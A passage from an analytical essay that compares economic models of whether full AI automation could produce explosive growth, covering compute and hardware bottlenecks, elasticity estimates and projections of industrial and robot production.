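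The second version gives a larger gap. It uses West German surveys of how the content of jobs changed from the 1970s, and assumes that American jobs changed in the same way. Software then grows by 3.9% a year and hardware by 0.7%, while the assumed improvement in technology falls to 0.7%. This leaves a gap of 2.5 points unexplained by technology. Growiec and colleagues regard the first version as conservative and the second as an upper bound on how much jobs changed, so the true gap is probably between the two.

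The four contributions add up almost exactly to actual GDP growth, but this is not a successful test of the model either, because Growiec and colleagues chose its parameters partly to match average GDP growth.

### Why fifty years of data cannot reveal a ceiling

The most important claim is that hardware and software are complementary, because a lack of hardware caps output only if they are. Growiec and colleagues assume this. They set the substitution parameter to −0.2 (an elasticity of 0.83) because, with suitable values for the other parameters, this roughly reproduces average GDP growth, labour's share of income and the pay premium for cognitive work.

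An elasticity above 1 would have fitted almost as well. The ratio of software to hardware rose only about 2.3-fold over the whole period, from about a third below its average to about 50% above it. In their formula, a ratio 50% above average raises output per unit of hardware by 25% if the elasticity is 0.83, and by 26% if it is 1.25, which would make the inputs substitutes. That difference is too small to detect in national accounts. But if software became a thousand times as abundant relative to hardware, output per unit of hardware would rise 15-fold with the lower elasticity and 136-fold with the higher one, and it would have a ceiling only with the lower one.

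Even in the first case, the formula allows output to reach about 60 times its starting level if hardware stays fixed and software grows without limit. Growth of 30% a year needed only about a fourfold rise in what each machine yields. So if we take the calibration literally, a lack of hardware would not hold growth down to anything like 20–30% a year.

Scarce things get expensive, but the price data are weak evidence that hardware is scarce. Growiec and colleagues find that the price of hardware rose quickly while the price of software hardly changed. However, they count all buildings as hardware, and building prices rose relative to equipment prices. Computers, the kind of hardware that should run short under the model, fell in price more steeply than any other category.

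### The forecast of tenfold growth

Since the measurements don't determine how fast a fully automated economy would grow, the forecast of 20–30% a year, about ten times today's rate, still depends on Moore's law. Growiec and colleagues cite Martin Hilbert and Priscila López for that pace, but elsewhere in the same paper they quote Hilbert and López's finding that general-purpose computing capacity grew by 58% a year from the 1980s. An economy growing at that rate would grow about twenty times as fast as it does now.

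Growiec and Prettner keep the 20–30% range in the April 2026 version of their paper. They add that economic growth should rise to match the growth rate of general-purpose computing and robots, not that of the computing power used to train leading AI models, which has grown much faster. They still expect no growth explosion if people keep making the high-level decisions.

The 2026 version also says more about physical limits. It mentions energy, the electricity grid, cooling and the difficulty of making chips smaller, but assumes that investment will keep any of these from holding growth back. Yet in slides from 2025, Growiec had listed reliable access to energy among the technologies a fully automated economy would need.

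### Computing power as a limit on AI research

Davidson uses the same kind of formula to study a narrower question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note for Forethought, the research organisation he had joined. He asks whether progress could keep accelerating if AI systems took over improving AI software while the stock of chips stayed fixed, or whether researchers would run out of computing power for their experiments. The note covers only AI research, so a limit there would not by itself limit the whole economy.

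The formula is

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power, L is the amount of cognitive work that AI does, and ρ measures how easily K and L can replace each other. Davidson sets α to 0.5, and K stays at 1. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so Y approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). When ρ is −0.2, this limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32. Unlimited cognitive work by AI could therefore make software progress about 30 times as fast as today, but no faster. A thousand times as much cognitive work would make it only about ten times as fast.

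| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | No limit |

The maximum is extremely sensitive to ρ. Critics at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, had pointed to an estimate of about −0.4 for American manufacturing, a value that would stop the acceleration early. Davidson thinks values between −0.2 and 0 are most likely for AI research. The middle row uses the elasticity that Growiec and colleagues chose for the whole American economy, but this match doesn't confirm either number.

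Davidson objects to the formula partly because economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two. He calls it "truly heroic" to apply the result to a world with thousands or millions of times as much cognitive work. He also points out that estimates over longer periods tend to show weaker bottlenecks, possibly because firms redesign production around whatever has become plentiful. Both points apply equally to Growiec's calibration.

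Davidson generally gives more weight to reasons specific to AI research. Better algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips, and researchers may learn to draw conclusions from smaller experiments. Smarter and faster researchers should also help more than a larger number of ordinary ones. Davidson says a washing-machine factory has much less to gain from improvements like these. His case against a limit in AI research is therefore compatible with a tighter limit in manufacturing, which is closer to what Growiec models.

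He accepts that hardware could still be a limit. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. If ρ is between −0.2 and 0, he expects the hardware shortage to matter only late in that rise.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity directly, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that computing power and researchers are easy substitutes.

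Whitfill and Wu get the opposite answer when they count experiments close in size to the largest models. These became more expensive faster than wages rose, because the largest models grew so quickly. The estimate falls to about zero, which means extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. But Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments, one of the inputs whose effect they want to measure, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

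Davidson had already argued that the number of such experiments fell over the past decade without slowing progress in algorithms. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero but weaker evidence against a milder limit, because the companies also hired many more researchers over those years. The question was still open in October 2026, when *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) left the effect of limited computing power on experiments and training to future research.

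### Beyond AI research

A later paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), extends the question to other parts of the economy by modelling research in several sectors. In the model, advances in one sector make research in the others more productive, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops are stronger than the diminishing returns to new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth reaches a singularity in under six years if AI does all software research and automates 5% of work elsewhere. Korinek, one of the co-authors, had reviewed Davidson's 2021 draft.

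In the paper's model, bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth as long as automation spreads quickly enough. The paper doesn't show that automation will spread that quickly. But the result shows how much Growiec's conclusion about hardware depends on his assumption that no discovery ever makes equipment itself more productive.

Damon Binder examines the physical economy more directly in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). He works at Coefficient Giving, which published Davidson's report before changing its name. Binder starts from official tables of what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017 and the buildings and equipment each used. He calculates that if robots replaced all workers and the economy reinvested everything it produced, physical output could double about once a year with no new technology. If people consumed half of the output, it would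 double every 20 months, growing about 52% a year.

In both Binder's and Growiec's accounts, growth depends on how fast machines can produce more machines, but Binder's limit is much higher. If capital yields a third of its value each year and 5% of it wears out, as in the rough figures used earlier for the whole economy, reinvesting everything would give growth of only 28% a year. Binder's figure is probably higher because his economy concentrates on machinery, materials and energy, and builds few homes or shops.

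His result measures physical output, which could rise much faster than GWP if goods became very cheap. It also describes an economy that already has the robots. Starting from today's factories, he expects total production to take several years to double and electricity generation about four. Mining is only about 1% of output, so he doubts that minerals would slow growth much. Replacing fossil fuels would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

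Binder also considers what happens if people still have to do one task in 20. Workers freed from the other tasks could move to that one, so production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. At 30% growth a year, this would take about 11 years, slightly longer than Davidson's definition of explosive growth requires. Even if Growiec is right that partial automation cannot sustain rapid growth forever, the world could still see a decade of explosive growth first. This assumes that almost everyone can learn the remaining work, which is optimistic if that work needs rare skills.

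Davidson, too, now pays more attention to physical industry. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, he and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why the case for self-improvement is stronger in industry than in software. They also consider whether the physical economy could eventually double every week, and how far natural resources would limit its growth.

Robot production is far below that pace. According to Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up*, output doubles about every three years on average across all types of robot, or grows about 26% a year. That rate is within Growiec's range, but people still run the factories, so it is weak evidence about a fully automated economy. Epoch AI finds that most components are not in short supply. The main exception is the high-precision reducer, a type of gearbox, which currently limits production of humanoid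 robots to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times what manufacturers now make.

Neither figure supports Growiec's view over Davidson's. Growiec and Davidson would both expect shortages of chips, power or robot parts when demand for AI rises faster than factories can expand, and such a shortage shows only that hardware is scarce now. Epoch AI expects the limit on reducers to rise as suppliers respond to demand.
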